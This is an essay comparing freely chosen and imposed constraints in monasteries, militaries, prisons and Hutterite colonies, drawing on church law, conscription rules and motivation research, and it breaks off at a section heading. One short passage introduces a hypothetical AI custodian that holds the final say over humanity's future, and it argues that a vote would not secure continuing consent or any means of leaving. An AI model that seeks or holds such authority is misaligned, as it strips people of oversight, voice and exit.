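# Freely chosen and imposed constraint: evidence from monasteries, armies and communes, and the case of an AI custodian

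## What makes a constraint freely chosen

Monks, soldiers and members of communes let other people decide when they wake, what they wear and what work they do, often for years, and many of them say they live well. Prisoners can live under similar rules, but few people would expect them to say the same. Consent is the obvious explanation for the difference. A *chosen constraint* is a lasting limit on a person's options that the person accepted when a tolerable alternative was open. An *imposed constraint* is a lasting limit that others set without the person's agreement. It is hard to establish whether choosing a constraint does any good by itself, because people who choose a hard life are unusual to begin with, and those who come to hate it tend to leave.

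### Three days under similar rules

Mepkin Abbey's *Our Daily Life* gives the timetable of a Trappist monastery in South Carolina. The monks rise at 3:40 a.m., pray at 4:00 and keep silence until after morning Mass. They work from 8:35 to 11:30 and from 1:45 to 3:30, pray together at noon and twice in the evening, and retire at 8:00 p.m., after the night's silence has begun. A monk under a vow of poverty owns nothing. Benedict, whose sixth-century rule many Western monasteries still follow, also left monks little privacy. He wanted them all to sleep in one room if it was large enough, clothed and with a light burning until morning (Christian Classics Ethereal Library, *How the Monks Are to Sleep*).

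In the timetable of Estonia's 2nd Infantry Brigade (2. jalaväebrigaad, 2024), conscripts wake at 06:00 and exercise at 06:10, then wash, clean and have an inspection. They train and work from 08:00 to 17:00, and lights go out at 22:00. Visitors may come on Sundays and holidays. A later order moved one battalion's waking and sleeping times ten minutes earlier for most of five months (2. jalaväebrigaad, 2026). *Living in camp*, a guide from Singapore's conscription office (CMPB), tells recruits that they must obey instructions, shave daily, keep their hair short and store their belongings neatly in a locker, and that officers inspect beds and barracks.

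The example of a prisoner's day comes from a minimum-security camp for women in Bryan, Texas. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Inmate Admission & Orientation Handbook* (2025) sets a general wake-up at 6:00 a.m. Each woman makes her bed the prescribed way, and staff inspect the rooms daily and publish a rating for each. The unit with the best ratings usually eats first. Inmates wear clothes that the prison issues or sells, may not hold cash, and keep only what fits neatly in their assigned storage space, which officers search.

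Monasteries, barracks and prisons have so much in common that the sociologist Erving Goffman grouped them as "total institutions". But monks, unlike prisoners, asked to be let in, and a conscript could be in either position.

### Four things that "voluntary" runs together

People who call a way of life voluntary may mean any of four things. *Entry consent* is agreement given once, on joining. *Continuing endorsement* is a member's present approval of the constraint, regardless of what they first agreed to. *Exit* is the real ability to leave, measured by what a member would lose in legal standing, money, skills and relationships. *Voice* is a member's power to influence the rules or the choice of who applies them.

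A monk might take lifelong vows of poverty, chastity and obedience at thirty and wish at fifty that he had not. His consent on entry was sound. *The Rule of Saint Benedict*, in Saint John's Abbey's wording, is addressed to readers "ready to give up your own will, once and for all", and he agreed in advance to go on obeying after he had stopped wanting to. This is a strong form of precommitment, the restriction of one's own later options for the sake of a present aim. By fifty, he no longer endorses the commitment. Nobody would stop him from leaving, but he has no savings, his trade is twenty years out of date and nearly everyone he knows is inside the monastery. At thirty, he could not have estimated how hard leaving would become.

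Plenty of volunteers may be in a milder version of his position. Britain has no draft, so everyone in its regular forces volunteered. Yet only 45% of respondents to the forces' 2026 attitude survey were satisfied with service life in general, up three points from the year before but down five from 2021, according to the Army Families Federation's *AFCAS shows improving satisfaction* (2026). Some of the other 55% may have been neutral, and a soldier who is not satisfied does not necessarily regret enlisting. Still, people who enlist freely evidently do not always approve of service life later.

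People can also approve of a constraint they did not freely choose. Estonia drafts its young men, and The Baltic Times' *Increasing number of young people keen to voluntarily enter conscript service* (2025) reports that 80% of that summer's call-up would enter voluntarily, up from 77% a year earlier. But a man who applies before his summons arrives may be choosing when to serve more than whether to serve. Even if he is entirely willing, and so endorses the constraint, his service is not a chosen constraint on the definition above, because the alternative to volunteering was compulsion.

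People's endorsement of a constraint can also change while the rules stay the same. *Pragmatic conscription* (Lillemäe, 2025), a doctoral thesis on Estonian conscripts, describes them as re-evaluating their service in response to how the army treats them. In *Finnish military fosters future leaders* (Mäki-Hokkonen, 2014), a Finnish volunteer named Sumelius reports having doubts many times during service but finding it all worthwhile in the end. This is one person's account in a promotional article, but it shows how a researcher's judgment of whether a soldier serves willingly could depend on when they ask.

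Nor is endorsement the same thing as being treated well. The Danish forces' personnel command surveyed 1,463 conscripts for Personelkommandoen's *Undersøgelse af værnepligtsuddannelsen, trivsel og krænkende adfærd 2025*. Of the women, 86.8% would recommend service to a high or very high degree. In the same survey 46.3% of the women reported at least one incident of unwanted sexual attention or harassment. If the same women answered both questions, about a third of them must have done both. (More than four in five conscripts of either sex gave their own motivation as a reason for applying, so the survey is a poor guide to how unwilling men fare.)

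Finland's voluntary military service for women is a clear example of exit because the right to quit freely ends on a fixed day. *Voluntary military service for women* (2025), a page on the state's public-service portal Suomi.fi, gives the content and requirements as the same as for men. A woman can quit without consequences during the first 30 days. After that she becomes liable for service like a man, and if she then objects on grounds of conscience she must do civilian service instead, according to EBCO, the European Bureau for Conscientious Objection. Until April 2022 the limit was 45 days. On day 31 she has the same entry consent and the same bunk as on day 29, and very likely the same opinion of the army, but she can no longer quit without consequences.

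Finnish men do not choose whether to be liable for service. The Conscription Act (in English on Finlex, the state's database of law) makes every male citizen liable from the year he turns 18 to the year he turns 60, with some exceptions. He can choose unarmed or civilian service, but if he refuses those too, the courts impose a monitoring sentence or send him to prison, according to Suomi.fi's *Military and non-military service*. He does have a small say in his conditions. A conscript who thinks the barracks air is bad can go to the brigade's conscript committee, one of several channels recommended by Defence Properties Finland, which looks after the buildings. Air quality is a small matter, and the committee may have no power over anything larger. Still, he has some influence over a place he did not agree to enter, while a volunteer in a less responsive army might have none.

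Some arrangements seem to give people a say but give them no power. At the Bryan camp, for example, unit managers may hold monthly town hall meetings, where staff announce policy changes and encourage the women to ask questions about the unit as a whole. Being able to ask about a rule has some value for the women, but it does not give them the power to change it.

### Would the same person fare differently?

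The causal question is whether a person who chose a constraint would fare differently if others had imposed the same constraint on him. This is narrower than whether monks are happier than prisoners. Nobody can observe the answer for any individual, since a man either chose his monastery or did not. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing people who chose a constraint with people who had it imposed on them, and the estimate is only reliable to the extent that the two groups are otherwise alike.

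Monks and prisoners differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of imposition. If a monk had been sent to his monastery by a court instead of choosing it, any resulting fall in his wellbeing would be the effect of imposition. If he were then moved to a prison under the same sentence, any further fall would be due to the institution. Any remaining gap between him and an actual prisoner would be a difference between people, since the prisoner may have been poorer, sicker or more troubled long before his trial. A survey of monks and prisoners measures only the total of these three effects, and a larger sample would not separate them.

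The institutional part alone could be very large, since a man alone in a cell with nothing to do might be miserable there even if he had asked for the cell. In the survey behind HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Purposeful prisons* (2024), 24% of prisoners in England and Wales reported less than two hours unlocked on a typical weekday, a further 44% reported less than six, and 7% reported more than ten. The monk at Mepkin is up for more than sixteen hours, with work and company for much of them. Time spent locked up can be hard to see in published timetables. Doing Time's *HMP Stafford, Regimes*, an unofficial and undated guide to one English prison, lists unlocking at 08:10, activities morning and afternoon, and lock-up at 19:45, which looks nearly as full as a day in the barracks. But inspectors who made unannounced visits to 12 prisons for HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *What happens to prisoners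 on a Friday?* found that in most of them the Friday routine typically ended with lock-up at lunchtime.

Finland offers a better comparison, because its female volunteers and male conscripts train to the same requirements, which removes much of the difference between institutions. But all the women applied, while the men include some who would have applied and some who dreaded being called up. If the women turned out happier, the reason might be that they chose to serve, or that army life suits the sort of person who volunteers, who would have done just as well as a draftee. Women in a mostly male barracks also have a somewhat different experience from the men, even with the same training.

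The effect of compulsion on one person may also depend on whether the people around him are compelled. A reluctant monk in a willing community would still have willing companions. If a court had sent all of them, he would live among resentful men under an abbot who had to police them, and the place would hardly be a monastery any more. A finding about forcing one person may therefore be weak evidence about forcing everyone.

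### Who stays

*Selection* is a difference between groups that comes from who joins or stays, rather than from what the group does to its members. Institutions often cause part of it by choosing whom to admit. ERR News' *Just 1 in 3 conscripts accepted as armed forces take 'gap year'* reports that in a year of reduced intake, Estonia's forces took about 700 conscripts, roughly a third of those who applied, and gave priority to people who saw a future for themselves in the forces. Contentment in that cohort would be weak evidence about conscription in general.

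The rest happens afterwards, as people drop out, and this can make averages very misleading. In an invented example, a monastery admits 100 people to its novitiate, the trial period before any vows. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, 60 of them score 7 and 40 score 4, so the average is 5.8. The 40 least happy leave before final vows. The example can be worked through under two assumptions, first that monastic life changes nobody's score, and then that it lowers everyone's score slightly.

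| Invented case | People counted | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| All entrants, on arrival | 100 | 5.8 |
| Those who stay, if the life changes nobody | 60 | 7.0 |
| Those who stay, if the life costs each person half a point | 60 | 6.5 |
| The same entrants with the door locked, if the life changes nobody | 100 | 5.8 |

The average among those who remain rises by 1.2 points although the constraint changed nobody. It rises by 0.7 points even when the constraint harms every person under it. An identical monastery with a locked door would start with the same people in the same frame of mind, and the only difference would be that 40 monks could leave the unlocked one. Someone who compared the two afterwards would find the free monks 1.2 points happier and might well wrongly credit their consent.

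Tracking individuals exposes the error, because each of the 60 who stayed scored 7 on arrival and still scores 7. Tracking the leavers is just as important. Suppose their scores rise from 4 to 6 after they leave. The average for all 100 original entrants is then 6.6, compared with 5.8 if no one could leave. That gain is a real benefit of freedom, but it goes entirely to the people who left, and those still living under the rule are no better off for having chosen it.

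Real surveys seldom follow people who leave. The British Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Continuous Attitude Survey 2026* (2026) covers trained regular personnel, so it excludes recruits who gave up during training and soldiers who have since resigned. The missing soldiers are unlikely to be a random sample, since the main reason personnel give for leaving is the effect of service on their families and personal lives. Just over 7,600 of the more than 32,000 people who received the questionnaire replied. The 45% who were satisfied are a share of those who stayed and replied, and the figure for everyone who ever enlisted could be a good deal lower.

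### The AI custodian

The same distinctions apply to an *AI custodian*, a hypothetical AI that keeps humans safe and provided for while holding the final say over their future. If a large majority voted to accept one, the vote would supply entry consent, but only from those who voted yes. It would not settle whether they would still approve twenty years later, or whether they could change the custodian's rules or leave. If the custodian's authority reached everywhere, nobody could leave, including the people whom the arrangement suited least.

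## How monasteries, armies and communes admit, bind and release their members

Institutions that ask people for years of obedience usually have rules about how long a newcomer may still turn back and the consequences of leaving after that. These rules show how much choice members had and when they had it, which a survey of contented monks or soldiers would not reveal. A Catholic nun may have nine years to decide before she takes her final vows. In the 2000s, the US Army could keep soldiers who had volunteered for a fixed term after that term ended.

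### The Rule of Benedict

Benedict did not want his monasteries to be easy to enter. Under chapter 58 of his rule (PALNI's *The Instruction for Receiving Brothers*, a translation from Saint Meinrad Archabbey), a newcomer must keep knocking for four or five days and put up with ill treatment before anyone lets him in. He spends a few days in the guest quarters, then moves to the novitiate, where a senior monk watches him closely and tells him about all the hardships of the life ahead.

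After two months the monks read the newcomer the entire rule. They tell him he may enter if he can keep it and is free to go if he cannot. If he stays, they test him for another six months and read him the rule again, then wait four more months and read it a third time. If he still wants to join after this year or so, he promises stability (to remain in the community), obedience and a monk's way of life. He signs a document and lays it on the altar, and from that day he may not leave.

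He must also give everything he owns to the poor or to the monastery, including the clothes he is wearing. The monks store those clothes in case he ever walks out. If he does, they take back the monastery's clothes but keep his signed promise. Benedict evidently expected some monks to leave despite the ban. Chapter 29, in PALNI's *Receiving Back Brothers Who Have Left the Monastery*, lets a monk who left through his own fault return up to three times, if he promises to reform and accepts the lowest place. Benedict doesn't tell the abbot in either chapter to fetch him back.

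A novice under these rules gives unusually well-informed consent to enter, since he has lived the life for a year and heard all its rules, but he cannot try out being unable to leave. The procedure is also highly selective, since rough treatment at the door turns away the half-hearted and the first reading comes with an explicit invitation to go.

Some monks never went through this process. Chapter 59 of *The Rule of Benedict* lets parents consent on behalf of a young son, offering him to the monastery by wrapping his hand and the written promise in the altar cloth. They also make it harder for him to leave by swearing never to give him any property, so that the prospect of it won't tempt him away.

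Once admitted, a monk has some say in decisions. Chapter 3 of the rule, CCEL's *Of Calling the Brethren for Counsel*, requires the abbot to consult the whole community on weighty matters, on the grounds that God often shows the younger monks what is best. The monks give their advice humbly, and the abbot decides as he thinks right. On smaller matters he need only ask the seniors. He must follow the rule himself, but no monk may dispute insolently with him.

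The monks have more influence over who becomes abbot. Chapter 64 gives the office to whoever is chosen unanimously by the whole community, or by a part of it, "however small", that has sounder judgement. It does not specify who decides whose judgement is sounder. If the community picks someone who will tolerate its vices, the bishop, neighbouring abbots or local lay people should block the choice and install somebody better. Chapter 63 forbids the abbot to use his power arbitrarily, but the only check it mentions on a harsh abbot is the account he will have to give to God.

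### Catholic vows today

The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, which governs Catholic religious orders, keeps Benedict's trial year and adds a longer trial after it. Novices must be at least 17 and can leave at any time. The novitiate must include twelve months in the community and normally lasts no more than two years. Members can then take temporary vows from the age of 18. These last three to six years, which a superior can extend to nine. Perpetual vows require a minimum age of 21 and three years of temporary vows, or slightly less in some cases. The shortest path from novice to lifelong member therefore takes about four years.

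Contemplative nuns, who live in enclosure and may go out only for specific reasons, wait longer. *Cor Orans*, the Vatican's (2018) instruction for their monasteries, requires at least a year as an aspirant, during which the woman and the community get to know each other. She then lives in the monastery for at least a year as a postulant, followed by two years as a novice and five under temporary vows. The whole process must take between nine and twelve years. Under the instruction, monasteries also may not recruit women from abroad merely to keep themselves going.

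This long trial makes leaving steadily harder during the years meant for deciding whether to stay. A woman who begins at 20 will be 29 or older when she makes her final vows. By then she knows the life far better than Benedict's novice did, but she has spent most of her twenties inside while her friends were learning trades and starting families.

The code also invalidates admission to the novitiate if force, grave fear or malice induced the person to enter, and the same defects invalidate temporary and perpetual vows. An invalid vow never bound the person, so they need no release from it. In the sixteenth century, the Council of Trent tried to stop families from putting unwilling daughters into convents. Milder pressure, such as a devout mother's hopes, would probably not count as grave fear.

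Release becomes harder at each stage. A member under temporary vows can leave when the term ends, but leaving sooner requires a grave cause and permission from the head of the order, given with the consent of a council. After perpetual vows, a member should not ask to leave except for "the gravest of causes considered before the Lord". The head of the order forwards the request, with an opinion, to the Vatican or, in some orders, to the local bishop. Permission cancels the vows unless the member refuses it when notified. A member can also live outside the community for up to five years under an arrangement called exclaustration, still bound by vows but free of the duties that do not fit the new life.

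These rules are church law, and in most countries the police will not bring back a monk who leaves. His superiors should look for him and help him return, but after twelve months of unauthorised absence he counts as dismissed under the code, subject to confirmation by the Vatican or a bishop, and dismissal ends his vows.

Money may do more than canon law to keep members from leaving. Their earnings belong to the order, and their pensions usually do too. Some orders let members keep ownership of what they brought while someone else manages it, but others require them to renounce everything before perpetual vows. A member who leaves "can request nothing" for past work, although the order should treat them with equity and charity.

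Members also have more formal say than Benedict gave them. An order elects its head, most superiors serve limited terms, and any member can send suggestions to the general chapter, the representative assembly that makes the order's rules. A superior who wants to dismiss someone for stubborn disobedience must give two warnings at least fifteen days apart and allow a defence. The head of the order and the council then vote by secret ballot. The member has thirty days to appeal, and an appeal suspends the dismissal.

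These protections are weaker when the superior is the one at fault. In 2022 Pope Francis gave superiors of self-governing monasteries the local bishop's power to dismiss members, but left it unclear who could dismiss the superior. The Vatican's *Rescriptum Ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) lets its office for religious orders authorise a bishop to dismiss the superior of such a monastery. The Pillar's *Leo amends Francis amendment to monastery dismissal process* (2026) traces this change to a Carmelite monastery in Texas, where the superior faced accusations of misconduct and the nuns rejected the bishop's authority to intervene.

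Formal rights are also of little use to someone who cannot safely exercise them. A Vatican commission concluded that many members of religious orders have been abused by people who manipulated their vulnerability (Mares, *Vatican's safeguarding commission publishes report highlighting risks of abuse in religious life*, 2026). It linked the danger to vows of obedience and to members' frequent financial dependence on their superiors (PBS News, *Vatican finds that many nuns and friars in religious orders*, 2026), and found that close community life and strict hierarchy discourage members from reporting abuse (The New Indian Express, *Vatican report finds 'many' of the world's nuns and friars*, 2026). "Many" is not a rate, so we can infer little from it about the average nun's experience. But a nun who spent nine years freely choosing her life could still be unable to protect herself from a superior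 she promised to obey.

### Temporary ordination in Thailand

Temporary ordination is normal in Thai Buddhism. Many men become monks for the three months of the rainy-season retreat, or for only a week or two, and then go back to their jobs and families. A monk who wants to leave makes a short formal declaration, and he can usually ordain again later. His family may have strongly influenced his decision to ordain, since a son's ordination traditionally earns religious merit for his parents.

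A long stay is therefore better evidence of continuing endorsement in the Thai tradition than in the Benedictine one. A Thai monk who has worn robes for twenty years could have left at any time without breaking a lifelong promise, so his staying is fairly good evidence that he still endorses the life, though by then he may have few other ways to earn a living. A Benedictine who has stayed just as long may be content, or may be keeping his word.

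### Enlistment and stop-loss

Soldiers usually commit to a fixed number of years. A monk's commitment is longer, but the state enforces only the soldier's. An American recruit signs an enlistment contract, and until it runs out he cannot resign as a civilian employee could. Unlike Finland's female volunteers, he has no right to quit freely once training begins. If he leaves anyway, a court-martial can imprison him for desertion or absence without leave. He can apply for early discharge, for example as a conscientious objector or because of hardship at home, but the service decides. He has no vote on the rules or on who commands him, though he can take a grievance to a civilian court or a member of Congress.

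The United States could also keep service members beyond the separation date in their contracts, under a programme called stop-loss (Henning 2009, *U.S. Military Stop Loss Program*). It first used the programme in the Gulf War of 1990–91, then in Bosnia and the Kosovo air campaign, and again in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Some critics called it a "backdoor draft". The Army wanted to stop soldiers from leaving just before or during a combat tour. It issued thousands of new stop-loss orders after the Pentagon lengthened tours from 12 months to 15, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army 'stop-loss' orders up dramatically over last year*.

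*Gates Approves Plan to End Army's Involuntary Extensions* (Garamone, 2009) reports that the Army was holding 13,000 soldiers in this way in March 2009, when Robert Gates, then defence secretary, announced that it would phase the programme out. An undated Congressional Research Service summary, *U.S. Military Stop Loss Program*, gives the number still held as nearly 8,000. Gates said that the extensions were legal and did not violate the enlistment contract, but that on this scale they amounted to "breaking faith". If he was right about the contract, the soldiers had legally agreed to be kept. But many had presumably planned their lives around the date they were given, and probably no one had read them the terms three times over a year, as the Rule of Benedict requires for novices.

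Stop-loss nearly isolates the effect of compulsion. The same soldier does the same job in the same unit, but his service stops being voluntary on the date his contract was due to end. If his wellbeing fell then, differences between people who volunteer and people who don't could not explain it. But the Army kept soldiers because they were about to deploy or already had, so the effects of combat would be mixed with those of compulsion. A researcher could address much of this problem by comparing the soldiers who were kept with others in the unit whose contracts had not yet run out.

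### Conscription in Europe in late 2026

In Europe, Finland and Estonia draft men, while Britain relies on volunteers. Germany suspended its draft in 2011 and is now recruiting volunteers while preparing for a possible return to conscription. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in November 2026 that the forces were exceeding the target in the new military service law and that conscription did not need to return for now (Deutschlandfunk, *Pistorius sieht Personalplanung der Bundeswehr auf gutem Weg*, 2026).

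The German armed forces' personnel office already collects data on people liable for service automatically from the registration authorities, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's notice *Bundeswehr erfasst Daten von Wehrpflichtige automatisiert* (2026). A government bill would also allow the state to call up reservists compulsorily. *Reservistendienst in der Bundeswehr soll neu geregelt werden* (Hausding, 2026) gives 15 October as the date of the bill's first reading. Applications for recognition as a conscientious objector rose in 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anzahl der Anträge auf Kriegsdienstverweigerung angestiegen* (2026). Some Germans may be applying because they expect a draft.

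A German who volunteers in 2026 chooses the constraint, since he could remain a civilian. The reserve bill might change what he is committing to, because someone who served voluntarily and went home could later receive a compulsory summons. If the draft returned, the number of volunteers would become as hard to interpret as it is in Estonia.

### Hutterite colonies and Hofer v. Hofer

The Hutterites are Anabaptist Christians who live in farming colonies, mostly in western Canada and the northern United States, and hold their property in common. They baptise adults, so people formally choose to become members, though most grew up in a colony and had already lived by its rules for years. Baptised men vote on colony business, women generally do not, and senior elders rule on church discipline.

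A Canadian tax case shows how little an individual Hutterite owns. A lower court had held that members must declare a share of their colony's farming profits as income, even though they had not withdrawn it. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that trustees received the income for the common benefit, so members owed tax only on the subsistence the colony allowed them.

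A member who leaves therefore gets no share of the property. In Hofer v. Hofer (1970), members expelled from a Manitoba colony after they turned to another church asked for part of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had accepted on joining that the property belonged to the colony. Members who validly lose their membership also lose the right to live in the colony, which can call for their physical removal. Alexi's *the colony is entitled to a call for expulsion*, an extract on a legal research site, quotes a judge in a later case who followed Hofer v. Hofer on this point.

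The later case came from Lakeside, another Manitoba colony. Church elders expelled a man named Hofer and several of his relatives, and when they refused to go, the church asked a secular court to remove them. The court ordered them out but let them stay until an appeal if they kept away from several buildings, including the dining hall, according to Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990). In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled for Hofer and his relatives because the colony had not treated them fairly when it expelled them. They had no opportunity to respond to the decision, according to Alexi's *the courts may not intervene in religious matters*, which also sets out the majority's view that courts should leave strictly doctrinal matters alone but act when civil or property rights are at stake.

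A Hutterite can thus ask a court whether the colony followed a fair procedure, but if it did, he still leaves with nothing. This can also discourage dissent among members who want to stay, because someone who could lose his home, his work and his whole social world in one decision has a strong reason not to argue with the elders.

It can also be hard to tell who chose to leave. Hutterites traditionally punish members by shunning them. A shunned member may have to eat and worship alone, or the whole community may avoid him. If he does not accept the punishment, the church considers him to have removed himself, according to the account of the Lakeside judgment in the Cult Education Institute's *Judgement of the Supreme Court of Canada*. A researcher who relied on the church's description might count him as having left voluntarily.

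### The rules compared

Temporary ordination does not need a long trial because a man who regrets it can go home. Catholic orders ask for a lifelong promise and give candidates years to decide. The American military is unusual because it makes leaving a crime and gives recruits no right to quit during training, though its members can expect an end date.

| Institution | Trial period | Information before commitment | Exit cost | Voice | Outside appeal |
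|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery under Benedict's rule | About a year | Life in the novitiate and three readings of the rule | Breach of a lifelong promise; loss of all property | Monks advise the abbot and take part in choosing him | Bishop and neighbours can overturn a bad choice of abbot |
| Catholic orders today | About four years at least; nine to twelve for contemplative nuns | Years of living the life, partly under temporary vows | Permission needed after vows; no claim to pay for past work | Elected head and representative chapter | Appeal to higher church authority against dismissal |
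| US military | No right to quit once training begins | Written contract | Possible prison before the term ends; the service may extend the term | No vote on rules or commanders | Civilian courts and members of Congress |
| Hutterite colony | No fixed period; most members grow up there before adult baptism | Usually a childhood in the colony | Home, work and any share of the property | Baptised men vote; elders rule on discipline | Courts can review whether an expulsion was fair |

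## Why choosing a constraint might change its effects

A Trappist at Mepkin Abbey gets up at 3:40 every morning to pray. If he chose that life, he may get something from it that he would not get if a court had sent him there. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what that might be and which part of the choice matters. It might be his current attitude to the early start, or the fact that he entered voluntarily. On the most sceptical account, the choice adds almost nothing, and he would do as well under any rule that gave him the same friends and purpose.

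### Obeying for one's own reasons

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, the most detailed account of why control might harm people. They argue that everyone needs autonomy, competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (connection with others). Deci and Ryan (2008) use autonomy in a narrow sense, describing autonomous motivation as acting with a full sense of volition and choice, and controlled motivation as acting under pressure that seems to come from outside the self.

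Independence, unlike autonomy, means not relying on other people or taking direction from them. A monk who owns nothing and obeys an abbot has very little independence, but he can still be autonomous if he agrees with the arrangement. A freelancer who works every weekend because she dreads failure is independent but not very autonomous.

The important factor in the theory is therefore why a person obeys. Internalisation means coming to hold an outside rule as one's own, and it can stop partway. *Adolescent Religious Motivation* (Hardy, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes four forms of motivation, from least to most internalised. The rule about rising at 3:40 can illustrate all four.

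Under external regulation, the monk gets up because a superior notices who is missing, and he would sleep if the superior were away. Under introjected regulation, he gets up without being watched because he would feel guilty lying in bed while the others prayed. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a student like this, who works hard and dutifully without anyone forcing her but has no sense of doing it for herself.

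Under identified regulation, the monk gets up because he thinks prayer before dawn is worth doing, including on mornings when he does not enjoy it. Integrated regulation goes further. He may also care about his work and find that he does it badly when he is tired, and he has settled how the two fit together. Ott (2024), in *Religious Value Transmission*, describes integration as the stage at which people can reconcile values that conflict. (A monk who simply loved singing psalms in the dark would be intrinsically motivated, and would hardly need the rule.)

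All four monks are in church at 4:00, so nobody could tell from the timetable why each one obeys. Deci and Ryan class external and introjected regulation as controlled, and expect monks who obey for those reasons to fare worse than the others.

In this theory, consent at entry matters only indirectly, because people's reasons for obeying can change after they join. Choosing a rule helps mainly because people tend to choose rules they already agree with. The theory therefore implies that a member's present reasons for obeying should predict his wellbeing, and that how he joined should add little to that prediction.

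The people around him can affect which reasons he ends up with. *Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) argues that social context influences whether people internalise a rule fully or only partly. *Understanding the psychology of religion* (Brambilla and Assor, 2020) reviews studies of how this happens in religious families and groups. Parents who see things from the child's point of view and offer choices tend to have children who identify with the faith. Parents who show more warmth when the child complies, and less when the child does not, tend to have children who introject it.

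In one study of young Italian Catholics, the best predictor of identification was having peers who lived out their faith convincingly. Their parents' example came next, ahead of anything the group's leader did to support autonomy. If novices are similar, they may learn to value the 3:40 start more from older monks who plainly want to be there than from the abbot's explanations.

### What surveys of believers show

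Ryan, Rigby and King (1993), in *Two Types of Religious Internalization and Their Relations to Religious Orientations*, compared introjection and identification in four Christian samples. The short form of their questionnaire lists four religious activities and three possible reasons for each, according to the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Self-Regulation Questionnaires (SRQ)*. Going to church because one is supposed to counts toward a person's introjection score, and turning to God because one enjoys spending time with him counts toward their identification score.

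Introjection correlated with more depression and lower self-esteem, while identification showed the opposite correlations, which tended to be stronger. Evangelical teenagers scored higher than a comparison group on the two scales, so an intensely religious setting may be associated with both more guilt and more conviction.

Later studies support the link between identified motivation and good outcomes better than the link between introjection and bad ones. Hardy and colleagues surveyed 2,982 American adolescents in five studies. Identified motivation generally went with better results on measures such as wellbeing and behaviour, and external motivation with worse, but introjection predicted very little. The pattern also extends beyond American Christians. *Effects of religion and type of religious internalization on the mental health* (2006) covers 82 Muslim and 37 Christian pupils in the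 Iranian city of Shiraz. The type of internalisation was related to all four aspects of mental health measured, while religion itself was related only to physical symptoms.

None of this comes close to testing chosen against imposed constraint. Ryan, Rigby and King's scale omits external regulation, which they found added nothing to its validity among their respondents, so their results leave out people who pray only because somebody makes them. The scale's wording is also a problem. Depression takes the enjoyment out of most things, so a depressed believer will probably score lower on an item about enjoying time with God, whatever his reasons for praying. And most adult churchgoers can skip a service if they want to, which a monk under vows cannot easily do.

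### Endorsement that the institution produces

One objection to relying on endorsement is that an institution may be able to manufacture it. A community that decides what its members read and whom they meet could bring them to value its rules sincerely. Their approval would then result from the constraint and be poor evidence that it suited them.

In Sherman's online survey of 306 people at a religious university, religious fundamentalism predicted identification, although a person's relationship with God was a much stronger predictor. Sherman had expected fundamentalism to contribute nothing significant, since earlier research had found conformity and identification to be unrelated. The result hints that someone can hold a belief as their own and also be unusually unwilling to question it.

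Defenders of the theory reply that autonomy is a form of functioning that is visible in people's physiology, brain activity and behaviour as well as in what they report (Ryan, Deci and colleagues, 2021). If they are right, a member who has merely learned to profess agreement should differ measurably from one who agrees. The research on families suggests a second reply, that an institution that works by guilt and withdrawn affection will tend to produce introjection rather than agreement.

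These replies are fairly convincing about crude pressure. They are weaker about a kind institution whose leaders explain the rules and listen to complaints. Its members are visibly content, but it never lets them meet anyone who lives differently. By Deci and Ryan's account, most of these conditions favour identification, and the members might show every bodily sign of autonomy. They might also be perfectly happy. Neither would settle whether their agreement gives anyone the right to rule them.

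### Justifying a hard choice

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and they often relieve it by changing the belief. Suppose a monk has given up a career and the chance of a family for a life in which he gets up at 3:40 to pray, and he finds it miserable. He can admit that he made a terrible mistake or decide that the early prayers are precious, and the second is easier to live with. Psychologists call this effort justification when people use it to justify a hardship. A man sent to the monastery by a court would not need to justify the hardship to himself, because he could hate being there and hold the judge responsible.

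On this view, Benedict's newcomer, who has to knock for days and put up with ill treatment, should value the monastery more because of how it received him. Self-determination theory gives no reason to expect that, and harsh treatment might well make him less likely to identify with the rule. The fondness of monks who got through such an entry doesn't show which view is right, because selection could also explain it.

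A better test would remove the choice after the fact. Suppose a contented monk of fifty discovers that his relatives tricked him into his vocation. He no longer has a free decision to defend, so if his contentment came from effort justification, it should fall even though his daily life is the same. If he gets up for prayers because he believes in them, he may be furious with his relatives and still want to get up.

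Dissonance might also change what people report more than how they live. A monk who has persuaded himself to value a bad night's sleep is still tired. If researchers asked him whether his life was worthwhile, his answer would suggest that choosing the constraint had benefited him, but measurements of his health or sleep might show no benefit.

### Limits that look final

In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people resist losing a freedom and want an option more once someone takes it away. He called this reactance. It seems to contradict the many studies, including those on dissonance, in which people talk themselves into liking whatever they are stuck with.

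Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, argue that people rationalize a limit if it seems absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, and react against it if it doesn't. In their two experiments, people viewed a driving restriction more favourably if it was sure to affect them, and less favourably if it might still fail. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that fighting an unbeatable limit is pointless, but wanting the lost option more helps a person who has a chance of beating the limit.

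On this account, whether people chose the constraint hardly matters, and being able to leave could make them less content. A monk in the last year of temporary vows might resent the 3:40 start more than one who has taken perpetual vows. Among soldiers whom the Army kept past their contracts, those who heard that the policy was under review might have been angrier than those who thought it would never change. Only this theory implies that discontent should rise as release becomes more likely, even if conditions stay the same or improve. Laurin and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in the Middle Eastern uprisings of the time, when people who had put up with a regime that seemed permanent saw similar regimes fall.

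Reading about a speed limit is very different from living under a vow. Laurin and colleagues also accept that some limits may be too sudden or too abhorrent for people to rationalise, such as a government's announcement that it would arrange all marriages. They add that whether people believe a limit is permanent may matter much more than whether it actually is.

People may also stop noticing a limit. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. A monk who has risen at 3:40 for twenty years may think of it simply as when the day starts. That would explain why he does not complain, but it is weak evidence that he is doing well.

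### Limits that serve the chooser

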